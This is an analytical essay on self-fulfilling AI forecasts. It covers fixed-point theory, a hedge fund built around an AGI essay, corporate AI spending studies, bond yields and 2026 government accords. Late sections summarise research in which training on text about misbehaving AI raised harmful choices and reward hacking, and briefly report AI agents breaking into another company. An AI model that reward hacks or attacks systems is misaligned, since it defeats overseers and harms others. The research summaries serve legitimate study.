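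MacKenzie also argues that people cannot make just any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published prices twice as high, traders who bought at those prices would have lost money steadily, and others would have profited from the error until the formula fell out of use. Physical limits constrained Moore's law in a similar way.

### When a public forecast can come true

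In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought any forecast published with authority would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how three economists answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can attract voters to the leader or win sympathy for the underdog. They showed that a forecast can come true even though people react to it, as long as their reaction has no sudden jumps.

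Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to herself and which therefore change nothing, from public ones. Let f be the published number of years until AGI arrives, and let h(f) be the number of years it actually takes once people have reacted to f. The public forecast is accurate if

h(f) = f

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that every possible forecast and outcome lies between 0 and 50 years, and let h(f) − f be the gap between the outcome and the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no outcome is below 0. If she publishes 50, the gap cannot be positive, because no outcome exceeds 50. If h is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 50, so a fixed point exists.

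Simon's argument can be drawn on a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The forecast equals the outcome along the diagonal, and any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

Continuity does not guarantee that an accurate forecast exists if the possible outcomes have no limit. Suppose AGI always arrived one year after the published date f, however late that date was, so that h(f) = f + 1. This function is continuous, but no forecast would ever be right. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, since a probability has to lie between 0 and 1.

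The result shows only that an accurate forecast exists. To find it, a forecaster has to know how people would react to each date she might publish.

### Three toy cases

The numbers in these examples are invented, and every forecast counts from the same starting day. Suppose first that early forecasts attract money, which speeds up development:

h(f) = 4 + 0.5f

Solving f = 4 + 0.5f gives a fixed point of 8 years, so a forecast of 8 would be accurate. If the forecaster publishes 3 years, AGI arrives in 5.5. Her forecast is wrong by 2.5 years, and it has brought AGI forward by 2.5 years compared with a forecast of 8. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling, since the outcome moves towards it without reaching it. If she then publishes 5.5, the outcome is 6.75. Each time she publishes the last outcome as her new forecast, she halves the remaining distance to 8.

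Now suppose that early forecasts frighten governments into slowing AI down:

h(f) = 15 − 0.5f

The fixed point is 10 years. If the forecaster publishes 3, AGI arrives in 13.5 years. Her forecast appears to be wrong by 10.5 years, but it delayed AGI by 3.5 years compared with a forecast of 10. If she wanted to delay AGI, the inaccurate forecast served her better than the accurate one would have. MacKenzie and Bamford describe a similar use of models in finance, where people adopted a family of models that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had advocated. They did so in order to make the world the models described less likely to come about.

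Finally, suppose that the government pauses AI development if the forecast is under 5 years, and that other forecasts have no effect. AGI takes 12 years with a pause and 3 without one. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast under 5 years leads to AGI in 12 years, and any forecast of 5 years or more leads to AGI in 3. The outcome jumps at 5 years, so the line in Simon's square passes from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

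The table shows what happens in each case if the forecaster starts with 3 years and keeps publishing the previous outcome as her new forecast.

| Forecast | Early dates attract money | Early dates cause caution | Dates under 5 cause a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After one revision | 5.5 | 13.5 | 12 |
| After two | 6.75 | 8.25 | 3 |
| After three | 7.38 | 10.88 | 12 |
| After four | 7.69 | 9.56 | 3 |
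| Fixed point | 8 | 10 | none |

In the example with the pause, the forecaster can still minimize her error by publishing 5 years, which misses the outcome by 2 years, whereas publishing 3 misses by 9. But 5 is also the shortest forecast that does not trigger a pause. If she cared only about her score, she would publish it, the government would do nothing, and AGI would arrive in 3 years.

A conditional forecast avoids the problem. "Three years without a pause, twelve with one" can be correct whatever the government does. The AI Futures Project similarly makes its forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. But if the government does pause, nobody can check the three-year figure.

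The government could also change the rule so that a pause depends on measured changes in AI, and publishing a different date would not start or end it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials reassess their plans when they observe specific changes, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

### How often reactions jump

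*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Public reactions to AI could also change abruptly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. This might happen before such AI exists. He offers historical analogies but does not estimate how likely it is.

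Large groups usually react more smoothly than a single official. If a hundred governments and companies each had a different threshold, they would respond a few at a time as the forecast got earlier. Suppose the outcome rises steadily from 3 years to 12 as the forecast falls from 6 years to 4. In that range h(f) = 30 − 4.5f, and an accurate forecast now exists at about 5.45 years.

Revising the forecast after each outcome would not lead to the accurate forecast, however. A forecaster who published 5.4 would see an outcome of 5.7. Publishing 5.7 would then produce 4.35, and publishing 4.35 would produce about 10.4. The forecasts would end up alternating between 3 and 12, as before. The outcome changes so much with the forecast that each revision overshoots by more than the last, until the forecast leaves the range in which people react gradually.

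### Performative prediction in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they retrain a model on data the model has influenced. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and creates traffic. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded this field with *Performative Prediction* (2020), which distinguished two things a developer might want from such a model.

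A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that appear after its release. Retraining it on those data would not change it, so it is the counterpart of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if, of all the models the developer could release, it has the smallest error once people have reacted to it.

A stable forecast, one that matches the probability it produces, can differ from the forecast with the best expected score, as a simplified version of the paper's coin example shows. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a coin will land heads, and the announcement changes the true probability to 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 75%, since 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. If she announces about 83% instead, the true probability becomes about 77%. She has overstated the chance of heads, but her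 expected score improves to 0.183 because her announcement made the coin more predictable.

A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by reporting her true beliefs when the forecast does not affect the outcome, but this can fail when it does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to make accurate predictions: learning how the world is, and steering it towards a state that is easier to predict. A good record does not show which of these a forecaster used.

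Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the error increases as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the direction and size of the next correction. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

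For a single number with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the toy cases where early forecasts attract money or cause caution, ε is 0.5, and each revision halves the distance to the fixed point. In the gradual version of the pause, ε is 4.5, which fails the condition. With a sudden threshold, no finite ε is large enough to describe the jump.

Even when the condition holds, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining reaches the stable model only after infinitely many rounds, so developers stop once the changes between rounds are small enough.

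AGI forecasters cannot rely on this procedure. A bank can retrain its loan default model every month, but AGI will arrive for the first time only once. The basic theory also assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data, whereas a forecast of AGI in five years would probably cause less surprise in 2026 than it would have in 2016. Forecasters revise their dates using new data on spending and capabilities, but they cannot observe how far off each earlier date was.

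### Accuracy and influence

If a forecaster predicts that AGI will arrive in 8 years and it arrives in exactly 8, her forecast may have had no effect, because AGI would have taken 8 years anyway. The result fits equally well with a world in which a forecast of f years makes AGI arrive in h(f) = 4 + 0.5f years, so that a forecast of 3 would have brought it forward by 2.5 years. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason, since the data that a stable model helps to produce never count against it.

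A wrong forecast is just as hard to interpret. If a forecaster publicly predicts that AGI will take 3 years and it takes 13.5, critics may call the forecast hype, and she may call it a successful warning. To decide between them, we would need to know how long AGI would have taken without the forecast.

A forecast can be accurate partly because it influenced events, so evidence of influence is not enough for critics to show that it is inaccurate, and forecasters cannot rely on an accurate record alone to show that they were only describing events.

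In some cases, several different forecasts could each be accurate. Merton's bank survives if depositors expect it to survive and fails if they expect it to fail, so either forecast would be correct. AI could resemble the bank if early forecasts set off a rush of investment and late ones made investors give up. Suppose AGI arrives in 5 years after any forecast of 8 years or less, and in 15 years after any forecast of 12 or more, with outcomes rising steadily in between. Forecasts of 5, 10 and 15 years would then all be accurate. The 10-year forecast is fragile, though. If forecasters start at 9.5 years and keep revising to match the outcome their last forecast would produce, they reach 5 within a few steps, and if they start at 10.4 they reach 15. The forecasts of 5 and 15 years are robust because the same process corrects small errors around them.

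A forecaster who understood this could not use accuracy to choose between 5 and 15 years. Her choice would be partly political, because it would help to decide how soon AGI arrived, and so how long governments had to prepare and who profited in the meantime. She could instead publish both dates and explain which decisions lead to each.

However, more than one forecast can be accurate only if people react strongly to at least some forecasts. In the example, publishing a date one year earlier brings AGI forward by 2.5 years over part of the range. If it always brought AGI forward by less than a year, only one forecast could be accurate. The argument that forecasters are choosing among several possible futures therefore depends on how strongly investors and governments respond to forecasts.

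## Have AI forecasts moved money, data centres and governments?

Nobody has yet measured how strongly investors and governments respond to AI forecasts. The closest evidence comes from particular cases, such as a hedge fund that grew out of an essay, and from statistical studies of what companies say and spend. Most of this evidence shows that people use forecasts, but much less of it shows that they would have acted differently without them.

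### What would count as evidence

The simplest way to check whether a forecast influenced a decision is to compare their dates. An essay published in June cannot have persuaded a backer who committed money in May. Dates can only rule out influence, though, because a decision made after a forecast may have other causes.

Stated reasons give more evidence that a forecast influenced a decision, especially when the speaker has nothing to gain from them. A chief executive who tells shareholders that superintelligence is close may believe it, or may want an expensive plan to look far-sighted. A decision is more convincing evidence if it makes sense only when the speaker believes the forecast.

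The best evidence would compare people who heard a forecast with similar people who did not. Suppose two electricity companies face the same demand, and a consultant tells only one of them about a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. If only that company orders new turbines, the forecast probably influenced its decision. Such comparisons are hard to find because people who already plan to invest in AI are more likely to seek out forecasts about it.

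Investment in AI may also have causes other than forecasts. Better products and rising revenue attract money whether or not anyone has published a forecast date. Forecasts and investments may also come from the same circle of people. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, describe AI as a project of companies and financiers who were building wealth and connections before ChatGPT appeared. They say that in 2023 entrepreneurs, academics and charities had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or a criticism of it, to win funding, while funders changed their strategies for fear of being left behind. They cite earlier scholarship for this, but they don't count grants or make a comparison with other fields. If they are right about the network, though, an investor and a forecaster may agree because they have been talking to each other for years.

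### An essay and a hedge fund

The most cited case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and in June he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms, called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. At the same time he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, to invest based on that view.

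The essay probably did not win over the fund's first backers on its own. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, the investor Nat Friedman reportedly got to know Aschenbrenner after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021. Some former colleagues suspected he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI. The backers may already have shared his view of AI, and the essay may have served partly as the fund's prospectus.

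The case is stronger for some later investors. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put in his own money and became an adviser, said he found the essay provocative and valued its inside perspective. Another investor was struck by Aschenbrenner's explanation that he chose a hedge fund over a venture capital fund because AGI would affect the whole economy so deeply that only the world's most liquid markets would let him profit fully from it. Both men connected their decision to the forecast, although they had an interest in praising a fund they partly owned.

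The fund then grew quickly. Goldman reported in October 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by February 2026 it was disclosing about $5.5 billion in US shares. A regulatory filing in March gave $9.3 billion, without subtracting borrowing. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the fund had passed $20 billion and gained more than 1,000% since its launch. By late July, Fortune (2026) put its capital at $45 billion. Because these figures measure different things, they are better evidence that the fund grew than of how fast it grew.

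The fund's returns also make it hard to tell why later investors put money in. A gain of 1,000% multiplies money by 11, so the Collisons' original stake, which the software company Valyu puts at $225 million in a newsletter, would have become about $2.5 billion. Unless the other founding backers contributed far more, most of the $20 billion must have come from later investors and from gains on their money. Those investors could already see the fund's returns. Some may have trusted the forecast, and others may just have wanted a manager who was making money.

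### From shares to data centres

Even if the essay did attract all this money, little of it went directly into building anything, because the fund mainly trades shares in listed companies. When it buys a share of Broadcom on the stock exchange, the payment goes to the previous owner, not to Broadcom. By contrast, a venture capital fund that buys new shares in a start-up gives the start-up money to spend.

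Share trading can still help a company indirectly, because a higher share price lets it raise more money from the same number of new shares and can make lenders more willing to lend. This matters more for a small company that needs outside money than for a large, profitable one. The fund's holdings included several companies that might benefit this way, such as the data-centre operator CoreWeave, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and former Bitcoin miners that were converting their sites for AI. A researcher could test the effect by comparing the amounts and terms of these companies' fundraising with those of similar companies the fund did not invest in.

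The influence is easier to judge in the case of Intel. Aschenbrenner's fund disclosed about $459 million in Intel call options, which gain value when the share price rises. Intel's shares rose in the summer of 2025 after the US government invested in the company and Nvidia bought a $5 billion stake. Aschenbrenner either anticipated these decisions or was lucky, and nothing suggests that he caused them.

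The other episode came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and many investors sold AI shares. Duncan told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's fund bought instead. A major technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." That would be a sign of influence, since the analyst gave a forecaster's opinion as a reason for not selling. But it is one second-hand story, and it concerns a decision to keep existing shares.

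The fund's difficulties in July 2026 are a better test of how much the AI boom depended on it. Technology shares fell sharply, and Fortune reported that Aschenbrenner spent the week before his wedding trying to keep the fund afloat. According to Valyu, the investment firm Citadel agreed to buy roughly $16 billion of the fund's shares after negotiating through the night. In the same month Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. If data-centre construction had depended on conviction like Aschenbrenner's, the biggest builders would probably have hesitated. Amazon's plans depend on its own customers and cash, and it had presumably made most of them before the fund ran into trouble.

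### What companies say and what they spend

Researchers have better data on thousands of ordinary companies than on a few famous investors. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) used data from 2018 to mid-2025 on about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China to look for "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. They scored each company's AI talk each quarter by how often its reports used AI terms. They raised the score if a vision-language model judged that the company's presentations exaggerated, for instance by illustrating bold claims with generic pictures. They also scored each company's investment, using its patents, its spending on software and similar assets, and the share of its pay that went to technical staff.

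Companies that talked more about AI invested more in the following year than others in their industry. One standard deviation more talk was associated with an investment score 0.052 standard deviations higher a quarter later. But some companies always talk more and invest more, perhaps because they are better managed or employ more engineers. Wen and Guo therefore added firm fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself at other times. The figure fell to 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no detectable rise in investment after a company talked more about AI than it usually did.

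Companies that had trouble raising outside finance tended to invest slightly less later if they talked more about AI. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, companies that had previously talked a lot about AI and invested little talked about it even more, and their investment fell relative to others in the same industry. Companies that exaggerated about AI had also been unusually keen to mention blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

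Investors did react to the talk. A one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with an extra return of about 1.3% around an earnings announcement. Wen and Guo also report that shares in companies that talked a lot and invested little did badly over the next 180 days, and conclude that investors eventually punished them. That conclusion is less secure, because they identified these companies using investment over the following four quarters, which overlap with the 180 days. A company whose sales collapsed would cut its investment and lose value, which would look as if investors had seen through its exaggeration.

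The study is good evidence that a company's excitement about AI does not simply turn into investment. It is weak evidence about AGI forecasts, because it measured how companies talked about their own use of AI. Wen and Guo also left out software, hardware and financial companies, so their sample excludes much of the industry that builds AI.

American companies' mentions of AI have also grown faster than their descriptions of using it. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, counted passages about AI in roughly 33,000 regulatory filings from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, while passages describing the company's actual use of AI rose 3.3-fold. Descriptions of actual use fell from about 26% of all AI passages to about 13%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements, not in announced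 plans or trials. Karasan avoids calling this hype, since a company may have a legal reason to describe a risk from AI that it does not use.

Neither study explains the surge in data-centre construction, and this kind of statistics may be unable to explain it. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used annual reports to score how deeply 510 companies had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025. They found no significant relationship between adoption and capital spending, and traced the surge in technology companies' capital spending to fewer than half a dozen firms over two years. With so few firms behind the surge, researchers cannot compare hundreds of exposed and unexposed companies and have to study each firm's decisions individually.

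### AI betas and later spending

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) does find a link between the stock market's view of AI and later investment. The study used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, and combined weekly growth in usage, spending and active users into one measure of AI consumption. It then calculated each American company's "AI beta", which is how strongly its share price tended to rise and fall with that measure over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

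Borri and colleagues took the betas from late September 2025 and compared each company's capital spending in its next three financial quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. They controlled for industry, size, past returns and several other characteristics. A beta one standard deviation higher was associated with about 9.6% more capital spending. With these controls, they found no such relationship for research and development spending.

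This study doesn't prove that belief in AI drives investment, because its betas follow actual use of AI, not forecasts of what AI will become. Suppose a company makes cooling equipment for data centres. Its shares rise when AI use grows, because investors expect more orders, and it later expands its factory to fill them. It would have a high beta and high capital spending even if nobody had ever predicted AGI. The study is still useful because it fixes the betas before the spending, so later spending could not have changed them.

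A researcher could isolate the effect of forecasts by calculating betas against changes in forecast dates, such as a large move in the Metaculus median or the publication of a new timeline model. If companies with high forecast betas later invested more than other companies equally exposed to AI use, the forecasts would be a more plausible cause. Forecast dates also move when a new AI model is released, so the researcher would have to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the release.

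### Why a few companies build data centres

Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, argues that faith in AGI drives the building of data centres. He thinks investors are following one another for fear of missing out, and he expects a crash. His clearest evidence is Sam Altman's remark that he did not care if OpenAI burned $50 billion a year, because it was building AGI. Storm also describes circular deals, in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI plans to buy Nvidia's chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the customer's money comes from the supplier.

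Altman gave a reason, but he was leading a company that depended on investors who hoped for AGI. Mark Zuckerberg's explanation is more useful, because he controls Meta and spends its own profits. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that losing a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example of a company that planned for superintelligence in five years and found that it was possible in three. In October he told investors that Meta was building capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic cases, and that it could use the extra computing power in its existing business if progress was slower.

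This is the best evidence that beliefs about timelines in general have affected spending on data centres. Zuckerberg mentioned dates and described how the choice of date would change the decision. Customers' orders can explain much of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google build, because those companies rent out computing power. Orders explain less of Meta's spending, because Meta had no such business at the time and Zuckerberg did not hint at starting one until July 2026, though better advertising systems may explain some of it.

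Apple spent far less on data centres than Meta did, although it had ample cash and its executives could read the same forecasts. Reading a forecast is evidently not enough to make a company spend as Meta did. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and its executives may also have thought the early dates in the forecasts were wrong.

Zuckerberg's remarks are harder to link to any particular forecast. He employs AI researchers and competes with companies whose leaders say publicly that superintelligence might arrive in three years, so he did not need to hear it from Aschenbrenner or the AI Futures Project. His remarks are consistent with Kokotajlo's defence of AI 2027, that executives would find another justification without it.

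Other executives have given reasons for investing that do not depend on AGI. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for the equipment. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. Pichai's argument still relies on a forecast, since he had to expect large gains from AI to think underinvesting was dangerous, but he could expect those gains without expecting AI to match people at most work.

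The OpenRouter data are also direct evidence of demand. Customers used about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 and about 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026, roughly 23 times as many. The data cover only about 2% of worldwide use and don't measure revenue, because token prices vary, but Borri and colleagues count only paid use. Storm wrote in late 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users, or 4 million people, were paying, but 5% of the 800 million weekly users he cites would be 40 million.

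Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, weighed both explanations using evidence up to May 2026. They cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for the year. They found real revenue behind the largest suppliers of AI infrastructure, but signs of a bubble among some start-ups, speculative data-centre projects and private AI companies. In some parts of the industry, capital spending had grown faster than the revenue it produced. One of their main examples is Nvidia, whose data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter. But much of that revenue comes from other companies' spending on data centres, so it isn't evidence that the spending is justified. Judging that requires knowing how much people pay to use AI.

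Demand probably explains most of the spending by companies that rent out computing power. Expectations about more capable AI explain more of the spending at Meta and OpenAI. Nobody has separated the two well enough to estimate how many data centres are due to the forecasts.

### What bond prices suggest

Bond markets offer a different test, because interest rates depend on what people expect over decades. Economists often describe the real interest rate with a formula of this kind:

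r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now, g is expected consumption growth, σ is the uncertainty about that growth, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and uncertainty is negligible, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A serious risk of human extinction would also raise the rate, because people who may not survive have less reason to save.

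Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found large movements, mostly in long-term bonds and typically downwards. Yields on government and corporate bonds stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or vast abundance, less likely.

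That is the opposite of what we would expect if each release had persuaded bond investors that AGI was close. It does not show that investors ignored AI, since a release can disappoint people who expected more from it. The sample is also small, and other economic news may have moved yields in the same weeks. A model release is a product as well as evidence about the future, so the study cannot show how investors react to a published forecast. The result does suggest that people who buy shares because they expect AGI soon had not persuaded investors in the much larger market for government debt.

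### Governments and warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In a speech that October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement and announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced AI systems. He hosted an international summit on AI safety the following week.

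The government had already announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, a month before the statement, mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI safely. The taskforce focused increasingly on the risks of advanced systems after June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead it. In an April essay in the *Financial Times*, he had called for slowing the race to build superhuman AI. The warnings therefore seem to have changed what the money was for, but they did not produce the initial sum. Sunak also had other motives, such as giving Britain a leading role in a field that American companies dominated. The statement he quoted gave no date or probability.

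The influence of forecasts is harder to trace in American cases. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority for AI supplies under defence rules. In June, Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and had made the same comparison. The timing and resemblance are consistent with influence, but the commission's main concern was China, which it had studied for more than twenty years, and its recommendation did not depend on AGI arriving by a particular year. Comparisons of AI with the atomic bomb were also common before 2024.

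The commission could only recommend such a programme, because it has no money to spend on one. A year later President Trump launched a national effort, the Genesis Mission, and his order also compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose was to apply AI to scientific research, using government data and computers, rather than to race to AGI as the commission had recommended.

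JD Vance appears to have read AI 2027, but the public record shows no change of policy in the direction that Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, almost certainly Kokotajlo and AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he did not know, because China might not pause too. The race he described resembles the danger that AI 2027 warned about. In February, before the scenario appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, which aimed to cut regulation and speed up permits for data centres. Reading the scenario may still have affected Vance's private views.

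### The 2026 calls to slow down

By the autumn of 2026, more influential people were arguing for caution. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Directly after the essay, Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, saying he agreed with the essay.

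It is less clear that the essay drew its force from a forecast. Amodei was partly describing the present when he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, was already starting across the industry. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies had paused some of their training before the essay appeared. After seeing AI agents break into another company, an executive could worry about control without relying on a forecast. Forecasts may still have shaped how Amodei interpreted the incident, because someone who expects rapid self-improvement will see an escape as an early sign of worse to come.

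Two government agreements followed within weeks. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

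The accord's auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, and the dialogue with China resembles the international cooperation he called for. Neither agreement commits anyone to a slower pace, which is the part of his proposal that depends most on a forecast. The accord is voluntary, and on the day he signed it Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Preparing a summit with China takes far longer than two weeks, so the essay can hardly have been the original reason for the talks. The summer's security incidents are at least as plausible a cause of both agreements, since an auditor or an incident channel is useful even if AGI is decades away.

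The clearest trace of forecasting is in official vocabulary. A decade ago "superintelligence" was a word used mainly by philosophers and AI researchers, and in 2026 the American government used it in the titles of two agreements. China's statement used a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). In Jasanoff's terms, a vision that once belonged to a small vanguard now has some official backing in Washington. The titles don't show that officials plan their budgets around the arrival of superintelligence.

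### Forecasts in the training data

Forecasts may also affect AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text that includes predictions about AI. A model trained on many stories in which AI deceives its makers might learn that AIs deceive people. A warning could then help cause the behaviour it describes, even if it persuaded no investor or official.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, some with extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly and others with extra documents in which they behaved well. When the models then had to choose between acceptable and harmful actions, those trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions more often. With more text about well-behaved AI, the rate of harmful choices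 fell from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but did not remove them.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Training a model on documents that discussed reward hacking, without giving examples to copy, changed how often the model did it. Further training removed the most serious behaviour.

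These experiments had comparison groups, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than any of the cases about money or policy. But they address a narrower question: how an AI behaves, rather than when AGI arrives. The researchers also wrote the documents for the experiments and chose how many to include, whereas the stories in *AI 2027* are a tiny part of the text used to train a commercial model. The models they tested were small by commercial standards. The result makes one kind of self-fulfilling forecast plausible, and developers can guard against it by changing the mixture of training text.

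### Predictions and the choices people consider

Another experiment tested whether a prediction can change a person's choice even when nobody tells her what it is. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. In the main version, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The contents were already fixed when she chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

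In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and about 15% with a random device. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39. No AI made any predictions, and the researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy. Naito and Shirado conclude that some people reasoned as if the AI already knew what they would do, which narrowed the choices they seriously considered.

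In a third study, participants read about everyday situations such as a job interview, and a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's. This is relevant to AI forecasting because most of the influential forecasts still come from people with a reputation for expertise.

In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and learned the result after each one. One group faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, and over the rounds more of them did so. Across both groups, the accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed its method. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the "both boxes" prediction came true at least partly because it controlled the payoffs. It left Box B empty in every round, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. A government can similarly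 make a forecast come true by funding only projects that fit it.

This game differs greatly from AI forecasting. Participants faced a prediction about their own next choice, while an AGI date concerns what thousands of companies and officials will do. The researchers also hid the prediction, whereas forecasters publish and explain theirs. Still, the study lends some credibility to the critics' claim that people may give up an option because they think somebody has already foreseen what they will do. A closer test would give officials the same facts about AI with an early AGI date, a late one or none, and compare the policies they were willing to consider.

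## Should AI futures be given probabilities or judged for plausibility?

Some STS scholars think a government can prepare for a technology without estimating when it will arrive. They want officials, scientists and the public to consider several possible futures while people can still change the technology. Forecasters reply that officials who refuse to state probabilities will still rely on implicit ones.

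### Anticipatory governance in practice

Social scientists developed anticipatory governance mainly for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) defines it as the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that new technologies raise. The paper responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change before people know what it will do, but by the time they know, companies, laws and habits depend on it, and change is expensive.

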